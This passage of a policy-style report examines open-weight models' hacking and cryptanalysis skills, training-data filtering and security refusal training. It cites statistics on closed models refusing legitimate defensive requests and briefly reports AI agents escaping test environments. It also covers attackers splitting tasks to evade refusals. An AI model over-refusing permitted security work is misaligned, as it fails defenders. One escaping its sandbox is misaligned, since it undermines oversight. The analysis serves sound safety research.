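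An earlier comparison has the same problem. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) presented this as a near tie, which is fair if "near tie" means that the test found no clear difference. But neither this result nor AISI's result for K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 establishes that the two models compared were equally good, and one could be twice as good as the other.

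Larger differences are easier to detect. The intervals for K3's single success in July and the best closed model's 7 successes in 10 attempts barely overlap, and the gap between the average steps reached, 17 and 28.5, also points to a real difference. Average steps are useful here because even a failed attempt adds information. On ExploitBench, the gap between 0 of 41 and 20 of 41 is too wide to be luck.

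For a release decision, the success rate matters more than the comparison. A developer whose model succeeds once in ten attempts cannot rule out a true rate of 40%. Even if the true rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten similar networks has about a 65% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. Twelve failures on "Zero Energy" are also compatible with a true success rate of about one in five.

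### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers often express the difference between open and closed models in months. They find the earlier closed model that scored about as well as the open-weight one and count the months between the two releases.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. On "The Last Ones" it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. The range therefore reflects the difference between two kinds of test, not a margin of error. AISI's earlier estimate, for open-weight models from January to September 2025, was 6 to 10 months.

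CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's security skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6. It combines results from many tasks using a method inspired by item response theory. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so testers can compare models tested on partly different tasks. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, one that is 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time. K3's position on this scale was especially uncertain because it rested on ExploitBench alone.

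Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on a single index of security skills. GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Open-weight developers may therefore be further behind in security than in other areas, although the two figures come from different months and different models.

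AISI and Epoch AI used different models and tests, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the lag was well under a year, but much weaker evidence about small changes in the lag. The estimate of about four and a half months for K3.1 Pro depends on matching two models that could not be distinguished in ten attempts. All these estimates also measure the lag from a closed model's release, and companies may have had the same ability internally for some time before that.

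A steady lag can still bring a sudden increase in risk. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in spring 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in attack skill, and in July it could not say whether open-weight models would repeat them. Open-weight models have now done so on the ranges, and there were earlier signs in exploit development. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but government testers also found a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

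Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027. Defenders can use the time until then, but developers should not treat the forecast as a fixed timetable.

### What the tests show about cryptography

There is much less evidence about cryptography, and most of it concerns closed models. AISI's 70 short tasks include cryptographic ones, but AISI publishes only a single average for all of them, so GLM-5.2's cryptography score could be much higher or lower than its average. According to Irregular, K3 solved several short challenges that involved attacking cryptography or forging certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, but Irregular doesn't say how many K3 failed. Such exercises usually contain a deliberately planted weakness.

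The most informative test uses real schemes. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) contains 191 tasks, mostly from schemes that cryptographers submitted to competitions for new US standards. Researchers had already found practical attacks on 49 of them. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model in the comparison, broke 65% of these, while four closed models broke 74% to 86%. Among the schemes with no known practical attack, GLM-5.2 broke the full-strength versions of 4.4%, compared with 5.9% to 8.9% for the closed models.

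GLM-5.2 came last, though not by a huge margin. It often found the right weakness but failed to turn it into a working attack in the time allowed. A user with more time or expertise could sometimes have completed the attack.

A model may break a scheme that experts have already broken simply by recalling the published attack. To check for this, Fluri and colleagues included a scheme whose efficient attack appeared after the models' reported training cutoffs. GLM-5.2 and the closed Claude Sonnet 5 failed at all five difficulty levels. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each succeeded on at least one.

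At least one model broke 14 of these schemes at full strength, but ten of the breaks relied on mistakes in the sample code and two on gaps in the written specification. Only two came from a flaw in the design itself, and closed models found both. An attacker may not care which kind of flaw a model finds, since people do use faulty code, but the results give no reason to think that GLM-5.2 threatens well-tested encryption.

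Researchers at Anthropic have gone further with Claude. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, an issue of a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that one of their results halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme not yet in use, and that another makes an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version repeats the cipher's scrambling procedure seven times instead of the usual ten or more. The best attack that Fluri and colleagues list for it takes about 2⁹⁹ operations. Even an 800-fold improvement on that would leave about 2⁸⁹, still far too many to carry out.

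Google DeepMind also announced in November 2026 that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in old 1024-bit RSA cryptography. One is a way to bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking 1024-bit keys in bulk.

US authorities have warned that recent discoveries by AI companies affect some cryptographic systems in use. Martin reports that Anthropic then decided to block all customers from using Claude to break encryption.

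None of this shows that an open-weight model can do the same. The HAWK result alone cost about $100,000 in usage fees, and experts had chosen the target. But the need for money and expertise doesn't limit the model's own ability, and a state would have both. Fluri and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 but not the stronger open-weight models that followed. A lag of 4 to 7 months on general security tasks may not apply to mathematical research, so the developer of a new model would have to test its cryptographic skills separately.

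A pre-release test of a model's ability to attack should not treat every success as a danger, because defenders can use the same skills. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to decrypt material that the intruding agent had hidden on public services.

### What distorts a score

Measurement errors can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Underestimates are the more serious problem before an open-weight release, because the release is permanent.

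Tests mostly overestimate a model's ability when the model already has the answer. A model with internet access may find a published solution, so testers usually block its access, but this does not always work. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a republished Wired article, several AI agents left their test environments in summer 2026, and independent researchers reported one case involving Kimi K3. If testers find that a model has been online, they have to discard the result or check how the model reached its answer.

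Disconnecting a model from the internet does not stop it from using what it remembers. In one test, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and gave the altered code to GLM-5.3. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on its memory of the original code. It could compare the two versions and notice what had changed. This makes a model look better at finding unknown flaws than it is. The same memory can still help an attacker whose victims run old software with well-known flaws, so testers should not dismiss these successes entirely.

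Testers often underestimate a model because of the software around it. They have to give the model tools, tell it what to do and manage a long record of its work, and a set-up that suits one model may limit another. Lee and Brumley found that mid-task advice helped some models and hurt others. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and says it probably underestimated both slightly. Testers can also mistake a refusal for a lack of skill, as may have happened with Apertus. A worst-case test, in which the developer deliberately modifies its model for harmful use, goes further than any test described so far.

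Limits on effort can have a similar effect. Testers may limit time, money, tokens or turns (a turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool). A time limit penalises a model whose provider is slow. In another exploit benchmark, a two-hour limit gave some models about eight times as many turns as others. Lee and Brumley chose a limit of 300 turns to avoid this, although the amount of thinking in a turn can vary greatly.

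AISI's limit for "The Last Ones" was 100 million tokens per attempt. K3 reached step 17 on average within that limit, and might have gone further with more. AISI tested the effect of a higher limit on its short tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models. It reports no such check for the range, where long plans make the limit more likely to matter. An attacker could use more tokens than the test allowed. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten times as many tokens would cost less than $500 with either model.

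## Removing attack material from the training data

If such tests show that a finished model is too good at attacks, its developer has no reliable way to remove the skill. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes tests of removal methods, using factual recall and code execution as harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. No method both withstood deliberate retraining and spared related useful skills. Data filtering starts earlier, by keeping selected material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues rank it among the strongest defences for open-weight models. However, the evidence for this comes from biology and medicine, and the best-documented attempt in security had a much smaller effect.

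### From a definition to a trained model

The developer first has to define the unwanted skill precisely enough that two people would sort the same documents the same way; "hacking" is too vague. A workable rule might remove finished exploits and lessons on turning a crash into control of a program, but keep explanations of why unchecked input, such as a caption, is dangerous and how to repair the code.

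The next step is labelling, which programs have to do because pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter for text related to biological weapons. The researchers used a language model to compile a list of characteristic terms from 24,453 relevant documents, and a simple word search then let through every document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the pretraining collection with very little computation. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, could then estimate how likely each remaining document was to contain unwanted material, and the researchers dropped documents that scored above a set threshold.

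Filtering can also target single tokens rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled individual tokens to remove medical knowledge and tried two ways of handling the medical ones. Masking leaves the token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it. Removal replaces the token with a neutral placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something from the masked tokens.

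After training, the developer compares the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Without this comparison, a low score could reflect either the filter or general weakness. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, and repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models to keep the totals equal.

The test also has to measure knowledge rather than guesswork. On the multiple-choice test of dangerous biology that the researchers started from, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they kept only the questions that other models could not guess from the answers alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side.

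### Missed material and lost material

Every filter makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some unwanted text, which the model then learns from, and it throws away some useful text. Two measures describe the balance:

recall = unwanted text removed / all unwanted text

precision = unwanted text removed / all text removed

Changing a filter's threshold usually improves either recall (the share of harmful documents it catches) or precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) at the expense of the other. When harmful documents are rare, a filter that wrongly flags even a small share of harmless documents can discard more of them than harmful ones. Suppose 10,000 documents in a million teach exploitation. A strict filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It misses only 500 harmful documents but discards 49,500 harmless ones, so its precision is 16%. A more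 lenient filter that catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.5% discards only 4,950 harmless documents but misses 2,000 harmful ones.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the last part of training, it removed 9.36%, compared with 4.96% for a version that used the classifier.

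Even a small amount of missed material can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019, picked up some basic French from short French phrases scattered through them. A filter that judges whole documents must either keep an English page with one French sentence or discard the page, but token filtering can exclude only the sentence. In tests with models of 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced medical knowledge, the target, as much as document filtering did, and did less damage to biology, the nearest subject that the researchers wanted to keep. They also found that a poor classifier can still work if the developer lowers the threshold for removing text and has enough text and computing power to tolerate the loss.

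Token filtering might help with a security advisory that explains a flaw and its repair but also includes a working exploit, because a filter could hide the exploit and keep the explanation. Filtering within a program would be more problematic, because code with missing tokens no longer runs and may teach the model to write bad code. Rathi and Radford trained on educational web text, so their results do not show how well the method works on code.

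### How long the ignorance lasts

When people can retrain a model, the amount of work needed to teach it the missing attack material matters more than how little it knows at release.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering some biology text out of the training data. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the biology test that did not show the answer options, and their knowledge outside biology showed no apparent decline. The researchers then trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant to regaining the knowledge, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid some of those later safeguards but did not restore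 the filtered models' missing knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer can do better than leaving material out. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting it.

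Their measure of durability is based on loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. Let L(M, n) be the loss of model M on unseen medical papers after n tokens of further medical training, and let L₀ be the loss of the unfiltered model. The durability of M is then

D(M) = the smallest n for which L(M, n) ≤ L₀.

D(M) is the amount of medical text needed for the filtered model to match one trained on unfiltered data. Dividing D(M) by its value for ordinary document filtering gives a relative score. The table shows D(M) in millions of tokens.

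| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Unlearning after pretraining, on top of filtering | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, relearning took about 20 times as much text with suppression as with filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Suppression reduced general ability only slightly. With suppression, the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with document filtering alone, but better than with token filtering.

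The absolute numbers are less reassuring. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or 0.010% of the model's pretraining data, and every method in the comparison reached the unfiltered level within the budget. A shelf of medical books would hold enough text. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this and describe their goal as making relearning harder, which they did achieve.

The two studies seem to disagree about how well plain filtering lasts. In *Deep Ignorance* it withstood retraining on 305 million tokens, but in the other study it failed after 0.10 million. Much of the gap probably comes from how each study defined recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs facts to answer an expert's questions. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also larger and trained on far more text. A durability figure therefore means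 little unless the developer states what counted as recovery. Even with the larger figure, the missing knowledge may still be within reach of a well-funded group, which could retrain for much longer. The 305 million tokens equalled about 0.06% of the pretraining text, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that token filtering slowed medical learning 7,000-fold in the largest, meaning that an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text equally well. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. These figures measure the gap in medical ability at release, not its durability. In the table above, which measures relearning, token filtering was only about twice as durable as document filtering.

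*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering leaves no information about the excluded documents in a model's weights, but does not limit how quickly the model can learn them later. In one experiment, a model reached about 59% accuracy on new material after 293 updates, and about 69% when some of its internal numbers were rescaled. A developer that has filtered its data thoroughly therefore still has to measure relearning directly. Relearning can be measured in units other than tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which applies the same idea to models of proteins, counts the computing power needed to recover the lost ability.

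These studies all tested biology or medicine, not hacking. The largest language model among them had 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. During training, the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it that. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security text in its general training data and to security exercises among its reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

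Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on the uncut data. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system and the programming platform Node.js, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. This is the highest level on ExploitBench, which the earlier Kimi K3 never reached.

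The four scores in the second column below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The other columns are derived from these scores.

| Model | Solved | Unsolved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks | 95% Wilson interval for 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5% | 19 | 71–97% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 18 | 65–95% |
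| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 17 | 60–92% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 7 | 17–55% |

Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro solved 57 percentage points more of the tasks than K3. The cuts reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points, though they doubled the share of tasks that the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker who moved from K3 to the filtered K3.1 Pro would still solve more than twice as many of these tasks.

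Even the small reduction is uncertain. Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders cannot rerun it. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, and the only other small sizes that fit are multiples of 21. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the attack material was removed. That difference could easily be chance, as could a difference of four tasks out of 42. The gap between K3 and either version of K3.1 Pro is too large to explain that way. Removing attack material probably did reduce the skill somewhat, but this comparison is a poor guide to how much.

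Outside tests confirm the overall rise. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 41% and K3.1 Pro at 64% on its index of security skills. On one of the firm's tests, based on CyberGym, the score rose from 58% to 95%. The firm had no version trained without the filter for comparison, so its results show only that the filter did not stop the model from improving. They are consistent with AISI's finding that K3.1 Pro could complete attacks on defended networks.

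AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It had not promised to make the model harmless. Maier adds that the company judges this against closed models that had been public for at least three months. A model that solves 81% of the tasks can meet that standard as long as others do better, and DeepSeek's open-weight model did on Moonshot's own test. The Artificial Analysis index ranks the two in the opposite order, with a version of V4.1-Flash at 57%. A developer that relies on other models being more capable should check its position on more than one test. It should also expect the level of capability this standard allows to rise every few months, whether or not defenders are ready.

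The timing of Moonshot AI's cuts matters as much as their size. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", so the company did not repeat K3's pretraining. It filtered the data for reinforcement learning and for mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining that uses a smaller dataset with more high-quality and specialised material. Any knowledge of attacks K3 had gained from pretraining was still in the model when these later stages began.

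O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered both the pretraining and mid-training text, and Glarou and Jaggi worked on pretraining from the first step. The skill missing from K3.1 Pro may therefore not be as hard to restore as the biology missing in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot's comparison measures what the model could do after the cuts, not how much further training would reverse them. Other people can also add security knowledge at the stage that Moonshot filtered. *MiST* (2026) describes a project that did this openly, training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on specially written security text.

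Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing a comparison at all. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Casper and colleagues make a similar complaint about model cards. Anyone judging another developer's claim of filtering should ask for the same model's scores with and without the filter, the number of tasks behind those scores, and the training stages the filter covered.

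### Why exploit skills are hard to filter out

The material that teaches exploitation is spread through ordinary technical writing, so the developer of a coding model has no list of what to remove. In some other fields, the dangerous material comes in a recognisable form. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, could use a list of viruses to leave out the genomes of those that infect eukaryotes, which include humans and other animals.

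Bug reports, fixes and discussions of flaws like the caption error are excellent training material for a model meant to fix bugs, but they would also help an intruder. A word search would not separate them from attack material, because "overflow", "injection" and "payload" also have innocent meanings in programming. In cryptography, a filter that removed every discussion of attacks would also remove most explanations of why good encryption works.

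A second difficulty is that exploitation depends more on general skills than on a body of facts. Glarou and Jaggi define the abilities they want to suppress as those a model can acquire only from text in a particular field. Medical knowledge fits that definition well, because a model cannot work out the usual dose of a drug by general reasoning. Writing an exploit fits it much less well, because it draws on reading code closely, understanding how memory works and trying again after a failure. A model learns all of these from ordinary programming, as Claude Mythos Preview apparently did. K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of the tasks, which is consistent with this, though some of its skill may also come from K3's unfiltered pretraining or from material that the filter missed.

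Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which abilities. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous skills can emerge entirely from text that a filter was right to approve. Developers could investigate both questions by training small models with one type of material left out each time. *MiST* includes experiments of this kind for the opposite purpose, to learn which types of synthetic text contribute most to a model's security knowledge. Without similar experiments on attack skills, developers are largely guessing at what to remove.

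Users can also easily supply facts that were filtered out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a research summary containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well because they could still use information in the text they were given. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics, blocked such answers, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the summaries and retrained the model.

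They add that someone who can find the right document can usually read it without a model's help, so the model may contribute little. This is more reassuring in biology than in security, where an attacker wants the model to do the work and the documents are normally at hand. Moonshot's own test supplied the source code and a hint, and a model working online could also look up the manual and the published description of the flaw. Filtering may still slow an attack, since a model that has to look everything up is more likely to lose track of the task, but it is a weaker barrier in security than in fields where the missing knowledge is hard to find.

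### What filtering costs

Filtering takes little computing power compared with training. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used for training, and the complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. The share should be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained.

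Filtering mistakes are expensive because, as Casper and colleagues warn, a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter did not work, and may then have to start again. Moonshot avoids most of this expense by filtering the later stages of training, but this leaves the pretraining data unfiltered. A developer can test a filter on small models first, but the results only roughly predict how it will work on larger ones. As models grew, filtering removed more knowledge in Rathi and Radford's experiments, while document filtering became slightly less durable in the DETER experiments.

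Filtering costs more if the developer also trains an unfiltered model, whether for comparison or to serve different customers. A company that wanted to publish a filtered model and give trusted security teams a complete one would have to pretrain both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a cheaper alternative in which a single training run places sensitive skills in separate modules, which the developer can remove before release. In its experiments, the trimmed models closely matched the abilities of models trained on filtered data. If this works for security, a developer could keep the attack module on its own servers and publish the rest.

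Removing attack material may also weaken a model's related skills. Of the drawbacks, this one matters most to defenders and has the least evidence. In the medical studies, knowledge of biology declined more than general knowledge did, which suggests that removal harms neighbouring subjects. In security, the neighbouring skills are debugging, code review and checking encryption, which are much of what people want from a coding model.

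The coding scores Moonshot AI reports show that a filtered model can be a very good programmer. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming tasks, narrowly behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On the company's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. But K3.1 Pro also received far more training than K3, so these scores don't isolate the filter's effect on coding ability. Measuring that effect would require coding scores for the unfiltered version.

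To judge whether filtering is worthwhile, a developer should also test the filtered and unfiltered models on defensive work: finding planted flaws, repairing them without breaking the program, and spotting mistakes in the use of encryption. If the filtered model loses two exploits out of 21 and a tenth of its ability to repair code, the filter has probably done more harm than good. Even a small reduction in attack skill may justify filtering if the model does just as well on the defensive tasks.

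Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. The filtered models might have been expected to do worse, because a model may need some knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise a request it should decline, and earlier work on abusive language had found that filtered models were harder to train to do this.

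## Training the model to refuse, and what refusals cost defenders

A good coding model keeps much of its ability to attack even after its developer filters the training data, so the developer may also train it to refuse harmful requests. This is unusually hard in security because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the closed models it tested refused a large share of legitimate security requests along with the risky ones, while the open-weight models refused almost nothing.

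### From a written policy to a trained refusal

The developer starts with a written policy on which requests the model should answer or decline. People and other models then produce examples based on the policy, and the developer trains the model on them. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe this as the usual practice in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They think developers pay too little attention to the policy, given how closely the model's later behaviour depends on it. Most of them work at Irregular, the company that tested Kimi K3.

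A policy that bans a whole topic, such as exploits, also shuts out people who repair software. Linder and colleagues would instead grade each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise it takes
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

Expertise is on the list because an answer that anyone could find with a web search adds little to an attacker's abilities. The developer then sets a rule based on the grades. The strictest rule described allows a request only if the possible harm is low and the benefit to defenders is at least moderate.

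They show how the first grade changes with four requests about the same private program. Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit for each flaw does the main technical work. If the user also asks the model to find vulnerable machines on the internet and run the exploits against them, the model does nearly everything. A developer could reasonably have the model start refusing at more than one of these points.

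The training examples need to include both requests the model should answer and requests it should decline, preferably in similar words. A model that has seen security terms only in requests it should decline may learn to avoid the whole subject. The wording of the example responses matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested training responses that give the reason for declining but leave out the sentence that declines. Models trained this way wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, and they held up about as well against attempts to talk them out of their safeguards. Both this paper and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) deal with general requests, so a developer would have to repeat their tests on security work.

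After training, the developer measures two kinds of error:

harmful compliance rate = harmful requests answered / all harmful requests

false refusal rate = legitimate requests declined / all legitimate requests

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test of harmful compliance. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b comes fairly close to this in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Attacks on it almost never succeeded, but in every language tested it also refused many harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning did well on HarmBench, but that benchmark measures only harmful compliance, so the good score could also come from refusing too much. Developers should also measure refusals both in ordinary use and when someone is deliberately trying to get around them, as Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) propose for AI agents that do security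 work.

### Requests with two possible senders

Each request in this table is an ordinary part of defensive work, and an attacker could send it in the same words.

| Request | A defender's reason | An attacker's reason | What the text cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how a published flaw works | To decide how urgently to install the repair | To attack systems that still have the flaw | What the user will do with the explanation |
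| Test this server for weak settings | To secure it | To find a way in | Whether the owner has agreed |
| Review this encryption routine for mistakes | To correct them before release | To read other people's messages | Whose data the routine protects |
| Work out what this malicious program does | To clean an infected machine | To copy its methods | How the user obtained the program |

Anyone can claim to own a server, so Linder and colleagues recommend judging a request by its technical content and ignoring its stated purpose. They found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions, because the two opened differently.

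Judging requests by their content removes this inconsistency, but it requires detailed knowledge of security practice. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for a way to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category. But Windows administrators do this quite often, and antivirus software would probably notice any abuse. On the network device, the request is less common and abuse is harder to detect, so a policy could reasonably treat the two differently.

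Even experts often disagree about such cases. In a study by Saebo and colleagues, three security experts rated 430 requests for a proof of concept, which is code or input that demonstrates a flaw, on a four-level scale from triggering the flaw to a finished attack. Any two experts chose the same level only 52.5% of the time. When the researchers divided the scale into a safe half and a risky half, two experts still placed a request in different halves 17.6% of the time. A model trained on such labels therefore learns from uncertain examples.

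Judging requests one at a time also misses an attacker who splits a job into many harmless-looking pieces. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their method alone cannot solve this problem, and recommend controls that assess a user's requests together. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot apply such controls to downloaded copies.

### How often models turn defenders away

CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that Meta published in 2024, included one of the first measures of false refusals in security. According to Hugging Face's *CyberSecEval 2*, the test used prompts that resembled requests for help with an attack but were explicitly harmless. Many models of that time answered these borderline prompts while still declining most unsafe ones. But real defenders seldom say that their requests are harmless, so the test prompts are easier for a model to judge than defenders' everyday requests.

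*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals in 2,390 real conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusals were most frequent for requests to make systems more secure (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%), and the models refused no requests to analyse logs.

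These rates are approximate because a program identified refusals by searching for set phrases, including "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. When three people checked 200 responses, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program had counted 50%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper limits, but their figures imply that the program also missed some refusals. About 35 of every 100 responses it counted as refusals were answers, and about 5 of every 100 it counted as answers were refusals. Answers were far more common than refusals in the full dataset, so if the checked responses were typical, the two errors roughly cancel out and the overall rate stays near 12%. The rates for individual tasks are less certain, especially for malware analysis.

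Models refused users who said they had permission, for example by mentioning the competition, more often than other users (21.8% against 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them, or that the claim marks the request as sensitive. When the researchers removed the claims and kept the technical content, refusals fell to 13.7%. Part of this fall could be chance, since a model may answer an unchanged request on a second try. The study also found a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both a claim of permission and typical attack vocabulary, but this is weak evidence because the other published rates imply that it rests on only about ten conversations.

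Saebo and colleagues tested newer models in a more controlled way. For each of 430 flaws from real software and security exercises, they made separate requests to find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept, and write a full exploit. They counted every request for an explanation as safe and every request for an exploit as risky. They used expert ratings to classify 157 of the proof-of-concept requests as safe and 273 as risky, for a total of 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

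| Model or rule | Safe requests answered | Risky requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 37.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 55.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 72.4% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 100% | 0% |
| Explain every flaw, but never write a proof of concept or exploit | 73.3% | 100% |

Saebo and colleagues add the two percentages and subtract 100, so a model that answers everything and a model that refuses everything both score zero. None of the ten models scored higher than the crude rule in the last row. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept, however harmless, and some also refused many requests for an explanation.

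The other two closed models answered some requests for code, but their refusals separated safe requests from risky ones poorly. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of requests for safe proofs of concept and 13% of requests for risky ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safe requests (93%) than the risky ones (76%), although a refusal policy should do the opposite.

The open-weight models rarely refused. Of the 1,290 requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten, and all ten of MiMo's refusals came from a filter run by the company hosting the model. On the requests whose results the researchers could check automatically, the three open-weight models completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks. Kimi models likewise attempted every attack in the government tests. These results suggest that several leading open-weight developers have done little refusal training for security,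 or that the training had little effect.

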